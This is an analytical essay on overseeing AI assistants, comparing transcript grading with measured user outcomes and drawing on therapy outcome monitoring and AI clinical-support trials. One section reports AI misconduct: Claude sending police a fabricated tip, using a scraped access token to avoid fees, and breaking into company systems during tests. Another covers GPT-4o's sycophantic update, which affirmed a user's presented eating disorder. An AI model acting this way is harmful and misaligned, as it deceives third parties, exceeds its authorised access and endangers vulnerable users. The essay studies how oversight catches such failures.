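Someone who relies on outcomes can answer that this bias comes from looking at one result at a time. Accidents on the way to the doctor happen to users with and without the advice, and over many users they cancel out. This is a good answer for common outcomes, but a much weaker one for rare disasters. If each user has a probability p of serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm among n users is

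(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If each user has a probability p of coming to serious harm, the chance of seeing no cases among n users falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If an analyst follows 800 users and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/800, or about 1 in 270. Across a million users, that would be about 3,750 people. A reader of the transcript can object to a reply that recommends a dangerous dose even if no one has taken it.

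### Wrongs that leave the user no worse off

Some misconduct would not show up in users' outcomes, no matter how many users an analyst followed. Suppose the assistant invents a study to persuade the woman to write down her worries, and she sleeps better as a result. The assistant has deceived her, but her better sleep would count in its favour. Misconduct can also harm people who never used the assistant.

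Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports several such cases. The company, which makes Claude, was examining how its models behaved as agents, which can act on websites as well as write replies. In July 2026, it had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page gave no description. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

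No user was worse off, because the task was a test. The police who received the tip didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, and they then found it in their records, marked as spam, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found most of the cases in its report by reviewing transcripts. In another case from the report, the user may have gained. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, the larger model Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. That would probably have counted as good help on a measure of how well the project went.

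More serious incidents also went unnoticed by the people they affected. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and that two of the companies had not noticed.

An outcome analyst could count false tips or intrusions that affect third parties alongside users' sleep and income, but only after someone discovers them, and here the discoveries came mostly from the transcripts. The analyst could more plausibly argue that we should use outcomes to judge how much an assistant helps and separate rules to cover what it must never do. Overseers would then still need to read transcripts, at least to enforce the rules.

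Reading transcripts can also miss incidents or find them late. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found the three break-ins but missed a batch of tests that also had internet access and contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as bad. Transcripts are also poor evidence of how often incidents occur unless the overseer publishes how many it searched. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) points out that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred.

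A reader also needs a standard to judge by. Anthropic had told Claude not to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but it had not forbidden submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view of such cases may change. Readers can see in the transcript what Claude sent to the police, but they have to interpret why Claude sent it.

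Software engineering offers a more controlled test of whether readers catch such departures. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, took working programs and made 500 small changes that broke the written requirements without failing any existing test. In one example, a program that should award marks only for exact answers accepts answers with a similar meaning. They then asked eight AI models to find the changes by comparing the code with the requirements. The models found some faults that the tests had missed, but they also overlooked many, and none scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any measure, even with a tool that organised the evidence.

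### Judging a reply before anyone acts on it

If we wait two months to see how users sleep, they will already have followed the advice. A reader can judge a reply before the user sees it, or judge a new model's answers to test questions before the company releases the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between layers of human oversight. In real-time oversight, a person can stop or correct a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, developers watch many cases, often over days or weeks, and redesign or retrain the system to prevent future harm. Outcome data can help with systemic oversight, but they come too late for real-time oversight.

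How much this matters depends on whether readers can recognise a problem in advance. Sun and colleagues tested this with 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. They gave models only the part of the session before the objection and asked which decision the user should have checked. Scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.61, depending on the model and measure, so a reader would have warned some users in time but missed many others.

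Transcripts can also show what to fix. If people who used a new version of the assistant sleep 0.1 hours less than people who used the old one, the company knows that something is wrong but not what. By reading the chats, it might find that the new version no longer asks about evenings before giving advice. Reading transcripts also let Anthropic explain the break-ins. The test instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. This points to faults in both the model and how people set up the tests, neither of which would have been apparent from a count of affected companies.

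But an explanation found in a transcript may be wrong. The missing question about evenings is easy to notice but may have nothing to do with the lost sleep. To find out, the company would have to restore the question for a random half of users and compare their sleep with everyone else's. Reading transcripts is a good way to find possible explanations, though the company can choose between them better by comparing outcomes.

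### The GPT-4o update

People who favour judging transcripts can point to the flattering update that OpenAI made in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An A/B test and experts' impressions of the update disagreed, and OpenAI followed the test.

OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who talk to each new model at length before launch. It calls this work "vibe checks" and intends it to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. Some testers worried about this model's changed tone and style, but none named sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering users. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

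The faults were plain in individual conversations. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. A reader can see that this reply was dangerous without a comparison group. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when the A/B results look good.

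The case is weaker evidence against judging by outcomes than it first appears, because the A/B test measured users' reactions, not how they fared. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who judges by outcomes would have made the same criticism. If OpenAI had followed the test group for two months and asked about their health, decisions and relationships, it might have found the harm, but the group would have had to use the flattering model for those two months.

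Some kinds of transcript judgment also failed. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's responses to prepared questions, also looked good, because none of those it used for launch decisions tested for sycophancy. The judgments that helped came from testers who were free to notice problems nobody had listed in advance. But OpenAI singled out their doubts after it knew how the launch had gone, and Baron and Hershey's students misjudged decisions when they, too, knew the outcome. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so we can't tell whether a vague sense that a model is off should usually stop a launch.

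### Readers who expect the assistant to be right

All these arguments assume that a reader can tell good replies from bad ones. That is harder when the assistant knows more than the reader and is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position in *Confirmation bias*, whose title refers to the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always, which a paid rater might also assume about a commercial assistant.

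In one study, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could check the claims online. Half also received GPT-4's guidance on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. So giving graders more time and a search engine to prevent careless grading can make them more confident in wrong answers.

In the other study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which answered 75% of them correctly. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 75% of the time without catching any errors. An overseer who knows only that graders are usually right can't tell whether the graders are evaluating the replies or just trusting the model.

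Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from earlier research in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They found that this advantage probably came partly from people knowing things the model did not. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though they may have talked longer about the questions they found hardest. The advantage of human knowledge shrinks as models improve, and these experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a paid rater grading a current model's advice on an unfamiliar subject may well do worse than the participants did. A sleep doctor grading sleep advice should do better, since the participants were not specialists.

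Half the participants in the discussion study first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Presenting both arguments therefore makes most sense for chats in which approving a bad reply would do far more harm than rejecting a good one, such as those about drug doses or suicide.

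## The case for using outcomes to direct and check the reading of transcripts

Overseers who take the combined position use outcomes to choose which transcripts to read and to check the readers' verdicts. Psychotherapists have done something similar since the 1990s, called routine outcome monitoring. Clients regularly fill in a questionnaire about how they are doing, and the therapist uses the results to adjust the treatment.

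### How the OQ-45 system works

One of the two most-studied systems uses the Outcome Questionnaire-45, or OQ-45. The psychologist Michael Lambert (2015), in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*, traces it to a consulting job for a health-care company that wanted to focus its case reviews on clients who weren't responding to treatment. It works like this:

1. Before each session, the client spends about five minutes answering 45 questions about the past week, covering symptoms, relationships, and work or study. Totals run from 0 to 180, and higher is worse. People who are not in treatment average about 45, and clients of outpatient clinics about 81.
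2. Software compares the total with an expected recovery curve, which researchers built from the scores of earlier clients who started out similarly distressed.
3. If the client is doing much worse than the curve, the therapist receives an alarm. About 20–40% of clients trigger one, depending on the clinic.
4. The client then answers 40 more questions about possible obstacles: the relationship with the therapist, motivation, support from other people, and recent events. The therapist sees the worrying answers, along with a decision tree and suggestions for what to do.

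In one of Lambert's examples, a student who was soon to marry wanted her therapist's opinion on wedding dresses. He thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. Then her scores set off an alarm, and her further answers pointed to a lack of support. He realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé, and that her mother used every conversation about the wedding to raise doubts. He suggested a joint session with the parents. He could not have learned about her parents' disapproval from the scores, but without the scores he might have kept his first interpretation.

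The recovery curve describes clients who were all in therapy. An alarm therefore shows that a client is doing worse than similar clients in treatment, but it doesn't show that the treatment is harming her. Staying on the curve also doesn't show that the treatment is helping.

### Therapists against the statistical rule

Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005), in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, tested whether therapists could tell which clients were getting worse. If they could, they would hardly need an alarm. For three weeks, 20 trainees and 20 experienced professionals predicted after each session whether the client would end therapy worse off than at the start. The therapists knew that they were competing with a statistical method and that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate, but they didn't see the OQ-45 scores.

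Of the 550 clients, 40 deteriorated. The therapists predicted that three clients would deteriorate and were right about one, a prediction made by a trainee. Lambert later reported that the statistical rule flagged 36 of the 40. The original abstract gives slightly different figures of 85% by the third session and 100% by the end of treatment, when a warning is no longer much use.

Neither account reports how many clients the rule flagged wrongly, but other studies allow an estimate. Ramsperger, Witthöft and Bräscher (2024), in *Bridging the feedback implementation gap*, cite two earlier tests in which OQ-45 rules produced false alarms at rates of 18.0% and 19.1%. Among the 510 clients who did not deteriorate, that would be 92 to 97 false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged clients who really got worse, would then be

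36 / (36 + 92) ≈ 28%

or 27% with the higher rate.

| | Clients flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Deteriorations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 3 | 1 | 33% | 39 |
| Statistical rule (false alarms estimated) | 128–133 | 36 | 27–28% | 4 |

The therapists were wrong about 41 clients, and the rule was wrong about roughly 100. But a low error count is easy to get when only 7% of clients deteriorate, since anyone who predicts that nobody will is right 93% of the time. The rule is better only if missing a deterioration does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems likely, because after a false alarm the client answers a few more questions and the therapist gives the case some thought.

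The estimate is encouraging for someone deciding which transcripts to read. The rule selects about a quarter of the clients, and that quarter includes 90% of the 40 who got worse. A random quarter would include about ten of them.

The contest favoured the rule, because the same questionnaire supplied the rule's data and defined deterioration. But the therapists also misjudged how clients were already doing, which reluctance to predict a rare event does not explain. Lambert reports that they judged nearly 40% of clients to be better than at the start when those clients were reporting more symptoms. *Clinicians' prediction and recall of therapeutic interventions* (Castonguay, Janis and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar contest involving children and adolescents, in which the clinicians did not predict any deteriorations.

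Castonguay and colleagues' study suggests that therapists know more about what they do than about how clients respond. After the third session, seven therapists predicted fairly accurately which techniques they would use with each of 30 clients. But the sample was small, and the therapists themselves reported which techniques they had used.

Written records also often omit worsening. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) examined therapists' notes on 70 sessions with clients whose scores had by then worsened by at least 14 points since the start of therapy, enough to rule out measurement error. Only 15 of the notes mentioned any worsening. Even when the score had worsened by 30 points since the previous session, only 13 of 41 notes did. Some therapists may have noticed without writing it down, and a transcript contains far more than a note. But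 Lambert cites research in which clients watched recordings of their sessions and revealed negative reactions they had hidden from the therapist, which a reader of the transcript would not have seen either.

### Whether the alarms help clients

Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart (2010), in *Enhancing Treatment Outcome of Patients at Risk of Treatment Failure*, pooled six studies with 6,151 patients, most of them at one university counselling centre. Therapists received alarms about some of their patients but not others. Patients who stayed on track did about equally well either way. Among those who fell off track, the results were:

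| Off-track patients | Number | Ended worse | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care, no alarm | 318 | 20.1% | 22.3% |
| Alarm to therapist | 427 | 13.6% | 30.9% |
| Alarm and support tools, everyone assigned | 415 | 11.3% | 37.6% |
| Alarm and support tools, completers only | 217 | 5.5% | 52.5% |

The support tools are the extra questions and suggestions in the last step of the system. Lambert's 2015 article reports that deterioration fell from 20.1% to 5.5%, but the second figure covers only patients who met certain conditions, such as staying in treatment long enough after the alarm. The usual-care figure includes even patients who left early. Patients who stay may do better for reasons unrelated to the tools, so it is fairer to compare 20.1% with 11.3%. At that rate, therapists would prevent about one deterioration for every 11 off-track patients.

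Even this comparison has weaknesses. Two of the three studies of the support tools had no usual-care group, so Shimokawa and colleagues used one from the other studies. In the third, therapists chose which patients got the tools. Both articles disclose that Lambert is a partner in OQ Measures, which sells the system.

Later reviews found smaller effects. *Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback* (Barkham, De Jong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 11 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The largest, covering 58 studies of various systems, put the average effect of feedback at 0.15 standard deviations for all patients, 0.17 for off-track patients, and 0.36 for off-track patients whose therapists also had support tools. Shimokawa and colleagues, counting everyone assigned, had found effects for off-track patients of 0.28 without the tools and 0.44 with them. An effect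 of 0.15 means that a random patient with feedback would do better than a random patient without it about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if feedback had no effect. A 2016 review for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found no significant effect overall but a significant one of 0.22 for off-track patients.

Barkham and colleagues also report smaller effects in studies that did not have the system's developer as a co-author, and in studies that measured results with a different questionnaire from the one that triggered the alarms. The second pattern may arise because therapists who see a client's answers every week end up trying to improve the answers rather than the client's health. A company that tracks one outcome measure for its AI could make the same mistake. A few studies also found that severely ill patients did worse when they got discouraging feedback and their therapists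 had no support tools.

Overall, the trials suggest that monitoring modestly benefits people who are doing badly, especially when the alarm comes with help finding the reason. They don't support the claim that monitoring cuts deterioration by three-quarters.

### The equivalent for an AI assistant

In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966), the physician Avedis Donabedian distinguished three things an assessor can examine. Structure is the setting of care, such as equipment and staff qualifications. Process is what the staff do for the patient, and outcome is what happens to the patient's health. Donabedian regarded outcomes as the final test of whether care works. But he warned that many other things affect them, and that an assessor can't tell from a bad outcome what went wrong.

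For an AI assistant, structure includes the model, its standing instructions and its safeguards. The conversation is the process, and the user's sleep two months later is an outcome. A grading rubric is a list of process measures, so the overseer needs evidence that conversations which meet its criteria lead to better outcomes. An overseer who combined the methods could:

1. **Sample outcomes with consent.** Invite a random sample of users who ask about sleep to answer a few questions straight away and again two months later.
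2. **Flag groups that do worse than expected.** Predict each group's later sleep from the records of similar earlier users, and compare the prediction with what the group reports.
3. **Read their transcripts.** Give readers chats from the flagged group mixed with chats from similar users who did as well as expected, without saying which are which, to prevent outcome bias.
4. **Retest the rubric.** Check whether higher grades go with better sleep among similar users, and rewrite any criteria that predict nothing.

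Suppose users who work rotating shifts sleep 0.2 hours less than expected. People who read their transcripts find that the assistant tells nearly all of them to get up at a fixed time, which they can't do, and that a criterion in the rubric rewards this advice. The retest shows that meeting this criterion is associated with better sleep among day workers but not among shift workers. The company rewrites the criterion, gives the revised assistant to a random half of its shift workers, and compares the two halves.

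The overseer flags groups of users, whereas a therapist's alarm concerns one client. If sleep varies among similar users with a standard deviation of one hour, a shortfall of 0.2 hours in one person is well within normal variation. In a group of 400, the average has a standard error of 0.05 hours, so a shortfall of the same size in the average is four standard errors and unlikely to be chance. But an analyst who checks 100 groups and flags any that fall two standard errors short will flag two or three by chance alone. It would be sensible to confirm each shortfall in a new sample before reading the transcripts.

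Psychotherapy clinics have tried much of this. They measure outcomes, flag clients and look more closely at the flagged cases, and trials have tested the combination. Some self-help software also collects outcomes. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, the online programme Learn to Live gives users standard questionnaires on depression, social anxiety or worry and puts the scores on a common scale. AI companies already read flagged transcripts, as Anthropic did when it searched for break-ins, but Anthropic flagged those conversations by their content rather than by how users fared.

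Researchers have also begun to check transcript scores against outcomes, adding to older comparisons of therapists' rated competence with their clients' results. A 2026 study by Faust, Awad and colleagues, in collaboration with the therapist-training organisation Sentio, found that automatic scores for emotional tone differed on average between clients whom OQ-45 rules flagged as at risk and other clients. Even a real average difference can be too small to identify individual clients, and a flag is itself only a prediction of a bad outcome. Using measured outcomes to choose which of an AI assistant's transcripts to read, and then to revise the rubric, remains a proposal.

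The therapy trials also tested an easier case, because a therapist who gets an alarm usually sees the same client the next week and can change course. An AI company that learns in June about advice from April can mostly help only future users. For the closer look, therapists relied on a second questionnaire and their own knowledge of the client, not on a stranger reading a transcript.

Collecting the outcomes would be harder as well. At the counselling centre that Hatfield and colleagues studied, a receptionist handed out the questionnaire before each session. Even so, of the more than 7,000 clients who came over five years, only 4,253 had two scores to compare. An assistant that emails its users after two months would probably get outcomes from a smaller share, and those who did badly may be the least likely to reply.

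### Objections from both sides

When outcomes direct the reading, unflagged conversations go unread. Suppose one shift worker in 500 gets dangerous advice and loses two hours of sleep a night. The group's average falls by 0.004 hours, too little for an analyst to notice. A wrong that leaves the user no worse off, such as an invented study or Claude's false police tip, would not affect the average at all. The overseer can set aside time to read a random sample of unflagged chats and have a grading model search all of them for known faults. Because these checks are still needed, the combined procedure can only add to ordinary transcript review.

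Outcomes can also get worse when the help is working. In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, experts in digital mental health agreed that a short-term worsening of symptoms can be an integral part of therapeutic change. Treatment for insomnia, for example, often includes sleep restriction, in which people spend less time in bed and at first sleep less. Good advice of this kind would look harmful if the analyst measured sleep after one week. Questionnaires may miss real harm too. *Deterioration in mental health* lists experiences that researchers have linked with getting worse, including loss of hope and leaving treatment early, and argues that scores alone may not cover them. A company that measured only hours of sleep would not learn that its advice had made some users anxious about sleeping.

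People who favour relying on outcomes complain instead that most of the reading could be wasted. At the German clinic that Ramsperger and colleagues studied, only 110 of 3,758 patients (3%) ended therapy reliably worse. The most sensitive rule, which predicted each patient's course from 30 similar earlier patients, flagged 96 of the 110 but also 1,220 others, so 7% of its flags were correct. A simpler rule flagged patients whose scores had worsened by a fixed amount since the start. It caught only 56 of the 110 but raised 130 false alarms, so 30% of its flags were correct. A company with few readers might prefer the simpler rule, while one worried about suicide risk might accept the extra reading. Some of the sensitive rule's false alarms were useful too. Among everyone it flagged, 26% improved reliably, compared with 41% of the other patients, so many of them were doing less well than they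 might have.

They may also ask whether the reading adds anything, since the company could try several changes to the assistant at random and keep whichever one improved sleep. The therapy evidence gives some reason to look at individual cases first. In the largest meta-analysis, alarms based on expected recovery had an effect of about 0.12 in off-track patients, compared with 0.36 when therapists also had support tools. But Shimokawa and colleagues found a smaller advantage for the tools, and the difference in deterioration (13.6% versus 11.3%) could easily be chance. In any case, the tools relied on specific questions to the client, not on the therapist rereading notes to find an explanation. An AI company that wanted similar results might do better to ask users in the flagged group whether they could follow the advice, and then use their answers when reading their transcripts.

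## Do expert ratings of professional work predict how patients fare?

If high grades for sleep advice reliably predicted better sleep two months later, an overseer could grade the chats without waiting to see how users slept. Doctors and psychotherapists have more evidence on this than AI companies do, because experts in both fields often rate treatment records while other researchers follow the patients. The most relevant evidence comes from Kenya, where an AI model checked clinicians' work.

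### The Penda Health studies

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. In 2025, Penda gave some of its clinical officers AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds nothing wrong, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. Patients never see the tool, and clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

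*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the rollout. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to get the tool. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After a month of settling in, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

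Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

The reported reductions imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Only about 4% of the patients who answered were not feeling better, so most patients whose treatment the physicians faulted were recovering anyway. Reducing errors could therefore do little to increase the number of recoveries within eight days.

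One analysis compared the ratings with what the same patients did next, and the result was the opposite of what one would expect. Only 7.9% of patients whose medication a physician had rated inappropriate sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients go elsewhere when they feel they haven't been given the medicine they need, whether or not they need it. An overseer who used outside visits as the outcome could therefore end up rewarding needless prescriptions. An outcome can be as misleading as a rating, so this result doesn't show that the physicians were wrong.

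*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed this with a randomised trial of patient outcomes. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know the assignments phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

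Six experienced family physicians, who did not know which clinicians had used the tool, rated the records of 2,000 visits. They also decided which reported events counted as treatment failures, so even the outcome depended partly on expert judgment. The results were:

| | Odds ratio, AI against no AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better rating for diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Better rating for treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
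| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The first two rows show that the physicians clearly preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. In the last row, a ratio below 1 means that patients did better with the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that they did.

### Two readings of the trial

The ratings may have failed to predict the outcome. The physicians were rating the clinicians' notes, and clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into them. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes. A fuller record may earn a better rating even if the patient gets the same treatment. Some of the trial's other results fit this explanation. The tool made no significant difference to whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics, or to how often clinicians diagnosed and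 treated high blood pressure. But some of these comparisons were small, with only 315 patients in the one on antibiotics for fever.

Alternatively, patients may have benefited, but the trial was too small to show it. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was a smaller fall of 5 failures per 1,000 patients, and the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, a fall of that size would prevent 2,000 treatment failures. The estimate depends on statistical adjustment, since the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2% against 2.0%). A trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospitalisation and death.

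A small effect would not be surprising. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. Better reasoning by the clinician therefore changes few outcomes.

Two weeks of follow-up may also be too short to show some of the benefits of better care. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician thought he had a cold, but the AI tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the tool, he would probably have got over the cold and might have counted as a treatment success after 14 days.

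Good advice can also make no difference because clinicians often don't follow it fully. The physicians in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The physicians considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

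A rough calculation shows how much can be lost along the way. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool got an early red alert in around 400 of every 1,000 visits. If 92% of those alerts were sound and clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the sound ones, the advice would take full effect in

400 × 0.92 × 0.195 ≈ 72 visits

Including partly followed advice would raise this to about 280. Suppose following the advice prevents a treatment failure in one visit in 100, an invented figure. The tool would then prevent between 0.7 and 2.8 failures per 1,000 patients, far fewer than the 10 the trial was designed to detect. A physician who rated all those alerts correctly would still learn little about how many patients the tool helped. The same could happen with good sleep advice that users stop following.

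The trial doesn't show which reading is right. Its results make it unlikely that the higher ratings came with a large fall in treatment failures within two weeks, but a modest fall is possible.

### Rating the record and seeing the patient

A study in Nigeria gives some support to the first reading. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics drafted a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback, and revised the plan if they wished. This produced two plans for each patient, one with AI help and one without.

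Academic physicians who later read some of the notes preferred the plans made with AI help. But physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement in the diagnoses or treatment decisions. Neither group knew which plans had used AI. With AI help, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

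The clinic physicians were also giving opinions, so this didn't test ratings against patients' later health. But it suggests that experts judging on paper can prefer a plan that looks no better to someone who has examined the patient. People who grade AI chats are in the position of the academic physicians, because they know only what the user typed and what the assistant replied.

Agreement between graders doesn't solve this problem. In the 2025 Penda study, two OpenAI models rated the same records as the physicians, and their ratings of history-taking matched the physicians' slightly more often than the physicians' ratings matched each other. The models' ratings also showed a larger benefit from the tool, with 19% and 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians had been revising their notes to satisfy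 one language model, and another was now grading them. Developers often check a grading model by comparing its grades with those of human experts. A close match shows that the model can replace the experts, but not that either's grades predict what happens to users.

### Recorded therapy sessions

Psychotherapy offers a closer parallel to grading a transcript, because raters watch or listen to recorded sessions. They score up to three things:

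- **Adherence** is how far the therapist uses the techniques that the treatment prescribes.
- **Competence** is how skilfully the therapist uses them.
- **Integrity** combines the two, and also requires the therapist to stay clear of techniques from other treatments.

A rubric that checks whether an assistant recommended a fixed wake time measures something like adherence, while an overall quality score is closer to competence.

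Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled the results of 36 studies. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, pooled 62, with 8,210 patients across all their analyses. They also separated out the studies that allowed for differences between therapists. Some therapists get better results than others for reasons such as warmth, and a study that ignores this may give the credit to technique. The correlations with patients' outcomes were:

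| | Webb and colleagues | Power and colleagues, conventional studies | Power and colleagues, studies allowing for therapist differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Competence | 0.07 | 0.17* | 0.03 |
| Integrity | not measured | 0.15* | 0.23* |

Only the correlations with an asterisk were statistically significant. The two for integrity come from only four and three groups of patients, and researchers did not all define integrity the same way. The competence correlation's drop from 0.17 to 0.03 may mean that raters were partly responding to personal qualities. But the lower figure comes from only 517 patients and is compatible with a true correlation of up to 0.21.

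If ratings and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.17 means that a patient whose therapist scores above the median has a 55% chance of a better-than-median outcome, compared with 45% for a patient whose therapist scores below it. With a correlation of 0.07, the chances are 52% and 48%. Differences this small can matter to a health service with thousands of patients, but they are of very little use for judging whether one session helped one person.

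Ratings predict outcomes better for some conditions than for others. *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* reports that the five studies of depression in Webb and colleagues' review had an average correlation of 0.28 between competence and outcome. Power and colleagues also found stronger results for depression, the strongest for anxiety (0.34), and a negative correlation for addiction. They suggest that competence may matter more in cognitive behavioural therapy, which requires therapists to use many complex techniques. If they are right, grades may be more informative when an assistant guides someone through a structured treatment for insomnia than when it gives general advice about a new job.

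The highest figure comes from *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012), in which competence ratings accounted for 48% of the variation in outcomes, a correlation of about 0.7. The researchers rewrote a general rating scale to fit this treatment, trained the raters thoroughly, and had them score two sessions per patient. Different people assessed the outcomes. This is one study and its result is far above the average, but it suggests that a purpose-built rubric might predict outcomes much better than a general one.

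A much larger study of routine care by Branson and colleagues, covering 43 therapists and 1,247 patients with depression or anxiety, found no overall association between ratings and outcomes. But *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* notes that in that study, patients of the top-rated tenth of therapists did best and patients of the bottom-rated tenth did worst. Ratings may therefore identify very good and very bad work even when they can't rank the work in between, and that may be enough for an overseer who only wants to catch the worst AI replies.

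### How a real link could stay hidden

Some of these low correlations may underestimate how much quality matters, possibly because of restricted range, meaning that the people in a study vary too little in quality for its effect to show. Researchers who run clinical trials select, train and supervise their therapists, so few do the work badly. The range can be narrow in routine care too. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024) found no link between ratings and outcomes at two Stockholm clinics, but all the therapists had formal training, and 76% passed the standard threshold for competence. The study also had only 85 patients.

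Lenient raters can narrow the range further. *A process-based competence evaluation for evidence-based dissemination (PROCEED)* mentions research in which 92% of novice therapists were rated "very good" or "excellent". Ratings of AI advice may have the same problem. The medical students gave a small model's sleep guidance 4.99 out of 5 for safety, so there was almost no variation that could predict anything.

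Unreliable raters can also hide a link between ratings and outcomes, and Muse (2013) notes this as a possible reason for the mixed results on competence. At Penda, two physicians independently rated each of 1,387 visits. Their agreement on whether the record contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement mostly averages out over thousands of visits, so Penda could still compare groups of clinicians, but a single physician's rating of a single visit is much less reliable.

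Both problems weaken a correlation in a predictable way:

r in a restricted group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

r with unreliable ratings = r × √reliability

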